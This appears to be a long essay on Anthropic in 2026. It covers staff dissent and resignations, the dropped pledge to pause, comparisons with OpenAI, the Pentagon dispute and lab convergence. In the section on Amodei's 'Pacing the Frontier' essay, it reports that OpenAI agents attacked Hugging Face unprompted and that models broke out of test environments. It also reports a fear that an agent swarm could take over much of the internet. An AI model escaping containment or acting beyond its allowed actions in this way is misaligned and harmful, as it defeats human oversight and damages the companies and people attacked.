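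Jan Leike has said much less about why he joined Anthropic. When he moved there in May 2024, shortly after publicly breaking with OpenAI, he said mainly that he was excited to continue the same research. His move suggests that he preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, but it shows little about which of Anthropic's claims he accepts.

If surveyed today, Carlsmith would presumably say that Anthropic does more good than harm, as he did before he started working there. A colleague who doubted this in 2025 and has since changed their mind would give the same answer. Outsiders know that the job didn't persuade Carlsmith because he is a writer with an audience and published his views before he joined. Few of the engineers and salespeople who joined in 2026 will have published their views of the company at length beforehand.

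Carlsmith considered whether the job would change his mind. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable" and said he would stay in touch with people of different views, but he declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions. He seems right not to promise that, since refusing to learn from colleagues would be a strange way to protect his judgement. But if his views converge with Anthropic's by 2028, he could attribute the change to what he learned there, while his critics could attribute it to his employer's influence.

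### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that his letter, which he also posted publicly, warned of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he said people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

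Sharma may have been accusing Anthropic of compromising on safety, as many readers thought, but he named no decision that he objected to, and he said he had seen the same failing in himself and in society at large. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* was unkind about the letter but right that it was vague. The letter is evidence of little more than that a senior safety researcher was unhappy at Anthropic.

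Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that many OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no competitor would act as responsibly as they would.

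Coxon described and rejected the framing that outsiders suspect labs of teaching. He added, in an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that the pressure to push ahead sometimes rested on what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If he is right, Anthropic's habit of comparing itself with less careful rivals affects how its staff judge risk.

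His resignation is credible partly because he gave up his entire grant of Anthropic shares, which begin to vest after six months, by leaving two months early. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his posts probably didn't help their price. However, four months is a short time to learn how people think at a company of several thousand. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was worried about what competition would make it do later. He left because of a prediction, and colleagues who knew the same facts could reasonably make a different one.

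Two current employees, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him in public. Marks, who leads a safety research team, said he was speaking only for himself. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his claim that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

Marks's remark about seniority counts against the view that working in a lab makes people complacent, since those who had been there longest should then worry least. But Anthropic's senior staff often joined early, when hardly anyone would have done so for the money, so they may have been more worried from the start. Fear of AI also doesn't put a researcher at odds with Anthropic, because its leaders give the danger as a reason for the company to exist, and the disagreement is about what to do next.

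### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They called for tools to slow down automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

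The published total of signatures covers several companies, so it gives only a rough idea of opinion at Anthropic. If 400 of the signatories worked there, they would have been less than a tenth of the staff. Employees who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily oppose it. Some won't have seen it, and others may have agreed with it but disliked petitions.

The request was also moderate. The signatories wanted it to be possible to slow down, but they did not ask their own employers to do so at once. Someone who believes that careful companies must stay ahead of careless ones could sign without giving up that belief, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would remove the reason to race. The signatories and Coxon might disagree quite deeply on this, although newspapers tend to put them on the same side.

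After Coxon's posts, the worry became visible to journalists. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger quote a group chat among Anthropic employees. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another thought it was good that Coxon had taken the chat public. Six of the people they interviewed, at several companies, said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. A longer version of the report, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), describes a cross-company group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to strengthen safeguards.

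"We've all been saying" can't be taken literally, because people choose whom to chat with, and a group that discusses the dangers of AI will mostly be people who worry about them. But the messages are useful in a way public statements aren't, because their writers were talking to each other and had no audience to impress.

On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Staff had asked for the means to do so about two months earlier, and they may have helped change his mind. But AI models had also broken out of test environments and attacked real companies that summer, which could have alarmed Amodei and the signatories separately. He might also have held the view for some time and found it easier to express once so many researchers had signed.

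His essay didn't settle the matter inside the company. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders told Mills the problems could be fixed, others wanted to halt training altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow or hold back releases even at a cost. Six days after that report, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

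Staff can evidently say some of this under their own names and keep their jobs. On 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Palisade Research published an interview with Tao Lin, who had worked on safety at Anthropic for about 18 months. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026), Lin put the chance of humanity losing meaningful control to AI at 20% and urged companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown, so Lin was arguing for more of something that Amodei supported. An employee saying that Anthropic should never have existed would be a much harder test of the company's tolerance.

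### The dropped pledge

Anthropic tested its employees' loyalty in a different way in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't keep its models safe enough. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes this change in a list of complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin, an outside critic. One would expect employees to complain too, because Anthropic had asked applicants how they would feel if it gave up its ambitions for the sake of safety, and it was now withdrawing a promise that might have required it to do so.

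No resignation or open protest over the change has become well known, though many employees may have been angry in private. Sharma left about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He may have seen it coming, but his letter doesn't mention it.

Staff may have kept quiet because they agreed that a company that pauses alone could hand the lead to a less careful one. People who joined Anthropic for that reason would find the argument natural. Others may have objected on Slack, or left the question to the people responsible for policy. Some had never put much weight on the pledge, so they were less likely to resign when it changed. In a footnote to his 2025 post, Carlsmith wrote that companies' ability to revise such policies showed the limits of relying on them, especially as competition grew.

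### Why the silence is hard to interpret

Hubinger, Marks, Lin, Coxon and Sharma are five people from a company that now has about 5,300 employees. If 20% of the staff think Anthropic should stop training frontier models, and one in 200 of those people says something alarming in public, there will be about five public critics. There will also be about five if only 2% of the staff think so and one in 20 of them speaks. We can therefore infer little about how many employees hold this view from the number of public critics, unless we know how hard it is for employees to speak publicly.

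Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge employees' concerns. A researcher who believes that an unreleased model is dangerous usually can't describe the evidence without revealing company secrets, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. Carlsmith negotiated the terms for his public writing in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. He also showed them his farewell post before publishing it. These terms are generous, and few junior engineers are in a position to ask for them.

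Loyalty is harder to observe. An employee who criticises Anthropic in public embarrasses colleagues she likes and may help competitors she trusts less. If she thinks she has some influence inside the company, she has another reason to raise her criticism privately.

Equity is the most obvious source of bias in employees' views of the company. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's stock market listing could make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking shares when his work might one day require him to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of bias remained.

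An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought his own shares hardly mattered. He planned to give much of the money away, and he expected his colleagues to give far larger sums to the same causes. He therefore estimated that even without his shares, he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. He thought people's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than equity does, and that even living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco has a bigger effect than equity. Another reader correctly replied that people are bad at noticing their own biases.

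If the employee's argument is right, an individual can't escape the bias by refusing shares, because the causes he cares about still depend on other employees' shares. The whole group would have the same bias, so it would be hard to detect by comparing one member with another.

Other distortions make dissent look more common than it is. Journalists look for worried employees because contented ones aren't news, and people with grievances have more reason to talk to reporters. Most of the evidence of dissent in 2026 comes from safety researchers, whose job is to think about what could go wrong. Very little comes from lawyers, recruiters or sales staff.

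### What a proper test would measure

To tell selection, influence and attrition apart, a researcher would have to ask the same people the same questions before Anthropic hires them, after a year there, and after they leave. She would also need to follow similar people whom the company didn't hire. The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed an offer, because they wanted the same job and had similar qualifications.

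The questions would have to separate forecasts about the technology, such as when AI will make a Nobel-level discovery, from judgements about strategy. The more useful questions would be about strategy, including whether the world would be better off without Anthropic, how likely the company is to stop training when it should, and whether a careful company ought to build frontier models even if others refuse to stop.

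Imagine that 400 new hires rate their agreement with that last idea from 0 to 10. All the figures here are invented.

| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 hires | 6.9 | – |
| The 40 who leave within the year | 4.2 | – |
| The 360 who stay | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Applicants who narrowly missed an offer | 6.5 | 6.8 |

A survey of only current staff would show average agreement rising from 6.9 to 7.9, but the company's influence probably accounts for only 0.4 of that increase. Attrition accounts for 0.3, because the 40 people who left had agreed less from the start, when the others already averaged 7.2. Another 0.3 is probably a general change of opinion, since the rejected applicants moved by that much without working at the company. If AI researchers who never applied averaged 4.0, selection would account for a difference of 2.9 before anyone's first day, several times the 0.4 attributed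 to influence.

The researcher would also have to survey again the 40 people who left. Those who turned against the company during the year are the most likely to leave, and omitting them would exaggerate its power to persuade. If people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, agreed with Anthropic less after leaving and selling their shares, some of their earlier agreement probably depended on the job.

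Such a study would be difficult but possible. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about two points, 400 people in each group would be roughly enough to detect an effect of 0.4 points, and Anthropic hired at least 3,000 people in the ten months to September 2026. Many rejected applicants would go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would influence their views, so the study would need to record where they ended up. An independent body would have to collect the answers and keep them from the company. Otherwise applicants would say whatever they thought might get them hired, and employees would worry about how their managers would react.

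Anthropic has already asked staff for their names and start dates in its *Claude at Work Survey*, which studied how they work with its models. Start dates alone would let it compare the views of employees who have been there for three years with those of employees who arrived last month. But the longer-serving group joined a small company with an uncertain future, and the newcomers joined one that was about to go public. If the two groups disagreed, the cause could be three years of hearing Dario Amodei's talks or the kind of person who was applying in 2023.

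## Have OpenAI and Anthropic become more alike since the split?

Outsiders can see what Anthropic does more easily than what its employees think. If the two labs have become more alike, that doesn't show that their researchers have adopted their employers' views, because companies with the same competitors and suppliers can end up acting alike even if their staff disagree. But if Anthropic's founders rejected OpenAI's strategy in 2020 and then adopted much of it themselves, the pressures on a frontier lab may matter more than the beliefs of the people who run it.

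### Measuring Anthropic against its founders' plans

Anthropic can be judged against two of Amodei's early statements. His founding vision in 2021, 龙 reports, was a safety lab of about fifty people, and he thought building AGI would cost about ten billion dollars. In his parting memo at OpenAI, he had described the ideal company as 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic stayed within the first plan for about a year. It had around 40 staff when it raised its second funding round in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It released Claude to customers in March 2023 and now has about 5,300 employees, more than a hundred times the planned number. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure,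 at about $895 billion, roughly ninety times what Amodei once expected AGI to cost.

The founders could have grown the company this much without changing their minds. They believed that safety researchers need frontier models, and fifty people could not have built the frontier models of 2026. Amodei may have underestimated the cost. But a lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars also needs customers, which made the second yardstick harder to meet. Daniela Amodei has called the company's growth a disaster of success, 龙 reports, and has wondered whether Anthropic might accidentally make things worse.

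The 75% is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its money and staff between safety and everything else. Ownership is one rough measure. A subsidiary devoted to public benefit holds just under 5% of the company, and the board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares would raise the charitable portion considerably, but Mint notes that the pledges aren't binding.

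Anthropic's description of its business to investors is more revealing. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company in effect estimated its opportunity at $40 trillion, the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic in 2026 looks like a market company by the definition in Amodei's memo. It also does a lot of safety research, but Amodei applied that label to OpenAI even though it too did safety research in 2020.

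### The two companies side by side

Anthropic's prospectus makes its finances easier to follow than OpenAI's. Goldman puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $25 billion at the end of February 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion in September. That would put OpenAI about level with Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

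| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and products | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from Claude and its coding tools | Perhaps $70 billion a year, from ChatGPT, its API and the coding tool Codex |
| Legal structure | Public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq | Public benefit corporation since October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation |
| Control of the board | An independent trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | The foundation appoints the directors |
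| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, without the old pledge to pause | Preparedness Framework, which since 2025 has let OpenAI relax requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards |
| Release decisions | Gave only selected organisations its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its cybersecurity abilities | Also keeps its models' most advanced cybersecurity functions for approved users |
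| Government work | Refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 | Signed a Pentagon deal the same week |
| Calls for regulation | Wants a strict federal law that leaves states free to go further | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025; called for mandatory national rules in 2026 |

The companies look most alike in the first two rows. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and Anthropic started as a company, but both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Both also have billions of dollars in sales and compete for the same customers.

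The two companies differ more in who is in charge. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that a majority of Anthropic's seven founders controls a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and that the company told investors the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders can use this power to resist shareholders who want faster growth, which is the pressure Amodei feared at OpenAI. But it also gives them a stronger formal position than Altman had in 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him. In 2020 Amodei wanted to report to the board because he didn't trust the man above him. Someone at Anthropic with the same worry about Amodei would find that most of the directors are independent, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects those directors.

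### The merger that almost nobody wanted for long

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to reuniting in November 2023, when they held merger talks that could have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Amodei had fought in 2019 to keep Microsoft from vetoing a merger with a safer lab, and four years later OpenAI's directors were considering a merger with a lab that he ran. The merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter was meant for a safer lab that was close to building AGI, however. Nobody claimed that Anthropic was, and OpenAI's directors turned to it because they needed a chief executive.

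In his deposition, Sutskever said practical obstacles ended the talks but didn't say what they were. One may have been that Amazon had agreed only two months earlier to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft, Amazon's main competitor in that business. Another may have been that most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave unless Altman came back. By then, ties to different investors and suppliers divided the companies at least as much as any disagreement about safety did, so the failure of the talks is poor evidence that the two labs still disagreed about strategy.

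### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, based on if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. That promise gave the policy its force, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

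Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a long post that never mentions the pledge directly. First, the tests gave less clear results than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but this doesn't show that the risk is high either. Second, it had hoped that governments would step in as models got more dangerous, and the US federal government mostly hadn't. Third, one company may be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. The research organisation RAND has said that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

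The new version lists separately what Anthropic will do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a safety roadmap with nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts will review some of these reports. GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

The main argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful lab that pauses alone may leave the world in greater danger. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If Anthropic pauses, a less careful rival might take its customers and researchers, move faster, and add two points that it otherwise wouldn't have, so the pause would make things worse. But if the rival would have trained nearly the same model anyway, and the pause speeds it up only enough to add a tenth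 of a point, Anthropic should pause. The argument depends on how strongly rivals react, which nobody has measured, and the company making the estimate would lose a lot of money by pausing.

This argument was also available in 2023, but Anthropic made the promise anyway, and it presumably helped attract worried researchers and reassure officials. Anthropic can reply that it expected governments to have acted by now. That is a real change in circumstances, but a promise to pause matters most when nobody else is willing to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed part of the change to "heightened competition".

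OpenAI had taken a similar position ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to stay more protective than that developer. Both labs' safety commitments now depend partly on what other developers do.

The episode also resembles the Microsoft merger veto of 2019, because in both cases a lab weakened a demanding promise before the emergency it was made for. Anthropic did so in a published policy that anyone could compare with the old one, whereas Amodei had to find the merger provision himself. That openness counts in Anthropic's favour, but in both cases the people relying on the promise lost it.

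### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months later Amodei seemed to move in the opposite direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he called on the industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate. He had come to this view because AI was speeding up the construction of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

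Amodei explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others called for one. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks even one or two years of careful study would be useful with today's models. His argument follows from Anthropic's old view that safety research needs advanced models, but it also means that the labs had to build something dangerous before slowing down made sense.

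He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

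Anthropic committed only to the first of Amodei's three steps. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly cautions that Altman wasn't endorsing the whole plan. Even so, half a year after Amodei had accused Altman of lying, the two men publicly agreed on the need to pace AI development.

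OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, which names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Several researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

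In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but notes that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Anthropic agreed to the same principle and has also begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concludes that neither lab gives them everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

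It is unclear how firmly Anthropic is committed to slowing down. thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that the company won't slow development unilaterally, beyond admitting evaluators. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to give in to business or political pressure. By then, Anthropic had reportedly postponed training its next model until at least January. That delay is better evidence of its commitment than either statement, though a couple of months is a short pause for a company with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

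### The Pentagon dispute

The sharpest difference between the companies appeared in the same week as the new scaling policy. Both had held Pentagon contracts since 2025, and the American military was already using Claude. The Pentagon now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might endanger national security. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

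Anthropic went to court, and Financial Express, drawing on the prospectus, reports that an August ruling largely favoured the company but that an appeals court upheld a separate supply-chain designation in September.

OpenAI said it wanted the same limits but protected them differently. It accepted the "lawful purpose" wording but pointed to existing laws, technical controls it would run itself, and oversight by its own staff. It claimed the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one of its kind, including Anthropic's. Altman also opposed the government's designation of Anthropic. A few days later he admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance.

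The companies therefore disagreed less about what AI should do in war than about which safeguards to rely on when a powerful customer wants fewer limits. Anthropic wanted a ban in the contract, while OpenAI was willing to trust the law and its own controls. Amodei had made a similar demand in 2019, when he wanted the Microsoft contract to protect the merge-and-assist clause. He seems to have kept his distrust of informal assurances when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

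Unlike most safety promises, Anthropic's refusal exposed it to immediate punishment by the government. The company could bear the direct loss, because the contract it had won in 2025 was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of the $19 billion in annualised revenue that Goldman reported for Anthropic that week. The designation threatened far more, since it could drive away other companies that do business with the military. Amodei may have expected to lose only the contract, but he went to court rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.

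### What each company wants from lawmakers

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

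The companies have differed over state laws for years. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, while OpenAI was asking the federal government to shield companies from differing state rules. Brockman has personally helped fund a political group that campaigns against state regulation, and Anthropic has given $20 million to an opposing group.

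OpenAI's worry about a patchwork of state laws has some basis, because fifty sets of rules might cost a great deal without making anyone much safer. Critics have also long accused Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow, and Anthropic, with $131.8 billion in the bank, can pay for audits more easily than they can. The two companies' positions moved closer in September 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. They now disagree mainly about whether a national law should replace state laws or set a minimum for them.

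### Why similar organisations grow more similar

In their 1983 article "The Iron Cage Revisited", the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Besides market competition, which drives out firms that do things badly, they described three pressures that can make organisations alike without making them better at their work. Governments and other organisations that a firm depends on can coerce it into conforming. Managers who don't know what works often copy a rival that seems successful. Professional norms spread among managers and specialists who have had the same training and belong to the same networks.

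Coercion has had mixed results. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which makes those documents more alike. OpenAI cited the voluntary White House accord when it announced its evaluators. But the strongest attempt at coercion, by the Pentagon, made the companies less alike. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to give way when they depend heavily on whoever is pressing them, but Anthropic had plenty of other customers.

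It depends far more on its suppliers and investors, and in this respect the two companies have come to look very similar. The Tech Portal lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Several of them, including Microsoft, also supply or invest in OpenAI.

Anthropic counts it as a success when other companies imitate its practices. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did so in December 2023, three months later, but DeepMind took until May 2024. Amodei also encourages imitation through hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice.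 Mowshowitz warns that candidates may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them in order to seem a good cultural fit, which could mislead rivals about what researchers want.

Altman's pledge on evaluators looks like imitation, since he made it in direct reply to Amodei's essay. But labs copy in both directions. Anthropic had been holding Claude back for research, then began selling it four months after ChatGPT became a sensation. It also changed its safety policy after OpenAI created an exception for reckless rivals, although the two companies faced the same competition and could have arrived at that exception independently.

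Shared norms may explain some of what looks like imitation. Anthropic developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with a group at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. That group later became METR, which OpenAI has now chosen as one of its assessors and which Amodei named as an example of a suitable evaluator. Members of the same small profession therefore helped write the safety policies and now inspect the labs. They also change employers often, as Jan Leike and John Schulman did. In July 2026, employees of several labs signed the same letter asking for the means to slow down. According to Goldman, the labs have also tested each other's models before release.

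Market competition, which DiMaggio and Powell left out, probably explains the largest changes. Anthropic needed frontier models and the money to build them, and it got that money from customers OpenAI also wanted. The other three pressures better explain the safety policies, since few customers read them.

### Has the disagreement been useful?

A split can do some good even if the two sides keep quarrelling, because it may stop everyone from making the same mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied this with a simple model in which a group of scientists must choose between two methods. Everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and they can find out only by using it. Each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, sees some of her colleagues' results, and updates her beliefs.

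Suppose that the new method succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and that three researchers start out 60%, 70% and 90% confident that it is the better one. Each tries it ten times. The first two are unlucky and get three successes each, while the third gets five. Three successes are about five times as likely if the method is worse, so the first two researchers' odds that it is better fall to a fifth of what they were. Five successes are equally likely either way, so the third researcher stays 90% confident.

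If the three share all their results, even the most confident sees both unlucky runs. Her odds that the method is good fall from 9:1 to about 0.35:1, a 26% chance, and she gives up along with the others. Nobody uses the new method again, so they never find out whether they were wrong. If they don't share, the first two give up but the third carries on, and she may eventually collect enough evidence to bring them back to the method.

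Zollman compared groups in which everybody sees everybody's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person sees only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often. In a 2010 paper he added that stubbornness can have the same benefit, since people with strong initial opinions don't give up after one bad run. He also found that combining stubbornness with poor communication can keep a group divided for too long. He used stomach ulcers as an example. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

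Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that the result holds only in fairly narrow cases, when the group is small, the evidence is limited and the two methods are hard to tell apart. AI safety may fit these conditions quite well, since there are few frontier labs and nobody knows which approach is safest.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit some of the model's other assumptions well, though. Zollman's scientists all want the best method and lose nothing when a colleague does well, but a lab that tests a slower and safer approach can lose customers to one that doesn't. His scientists can also repeat a failed trial, whereas a failed trial with a very powerful AI might harm everyone. And his scientists learn from each other's evidence, while labs often hide their most valuable results and see mainly what their competitors release and how much money it makes. If either company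 copies the other's product because it is selling, the number of approaches shrinks without anyone having learned which was safer.

The companies also know each other's safety work fairly well, since they publish much of it and hire each other's researchers. Their leaders' dislike of each other may have done more to keep the companies different than any lack of information. Dislike is an unpleasant source of diversity, but in Zollman's model stubbornness has the same effect whatever its cause.

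Anthropic's differences with OpenAI have produced some evidence that others can use. Anthropic showed other labs that a company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, suffer an official designation and still complete the largest share offering on record nine months later. Its attempt to define dangerous capabilities in advance also showed them how hard it is to tell when a model has reached that threshold. These lessons would have been less clear if the founders had stayed at OpenAI and been overruled.

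But both companies are experimenting only with ways of building frontier AI, and neither is testing what happens if a leading lab stops. The pledge in Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy might eventually have forced it to run something like that test and find out whether its rivals would speed up, slow down or hardly notice, but Anthropic withdrew the pledge before that happened. It has now postponed training until January, which is a much smaller test of how the other labs will respond.
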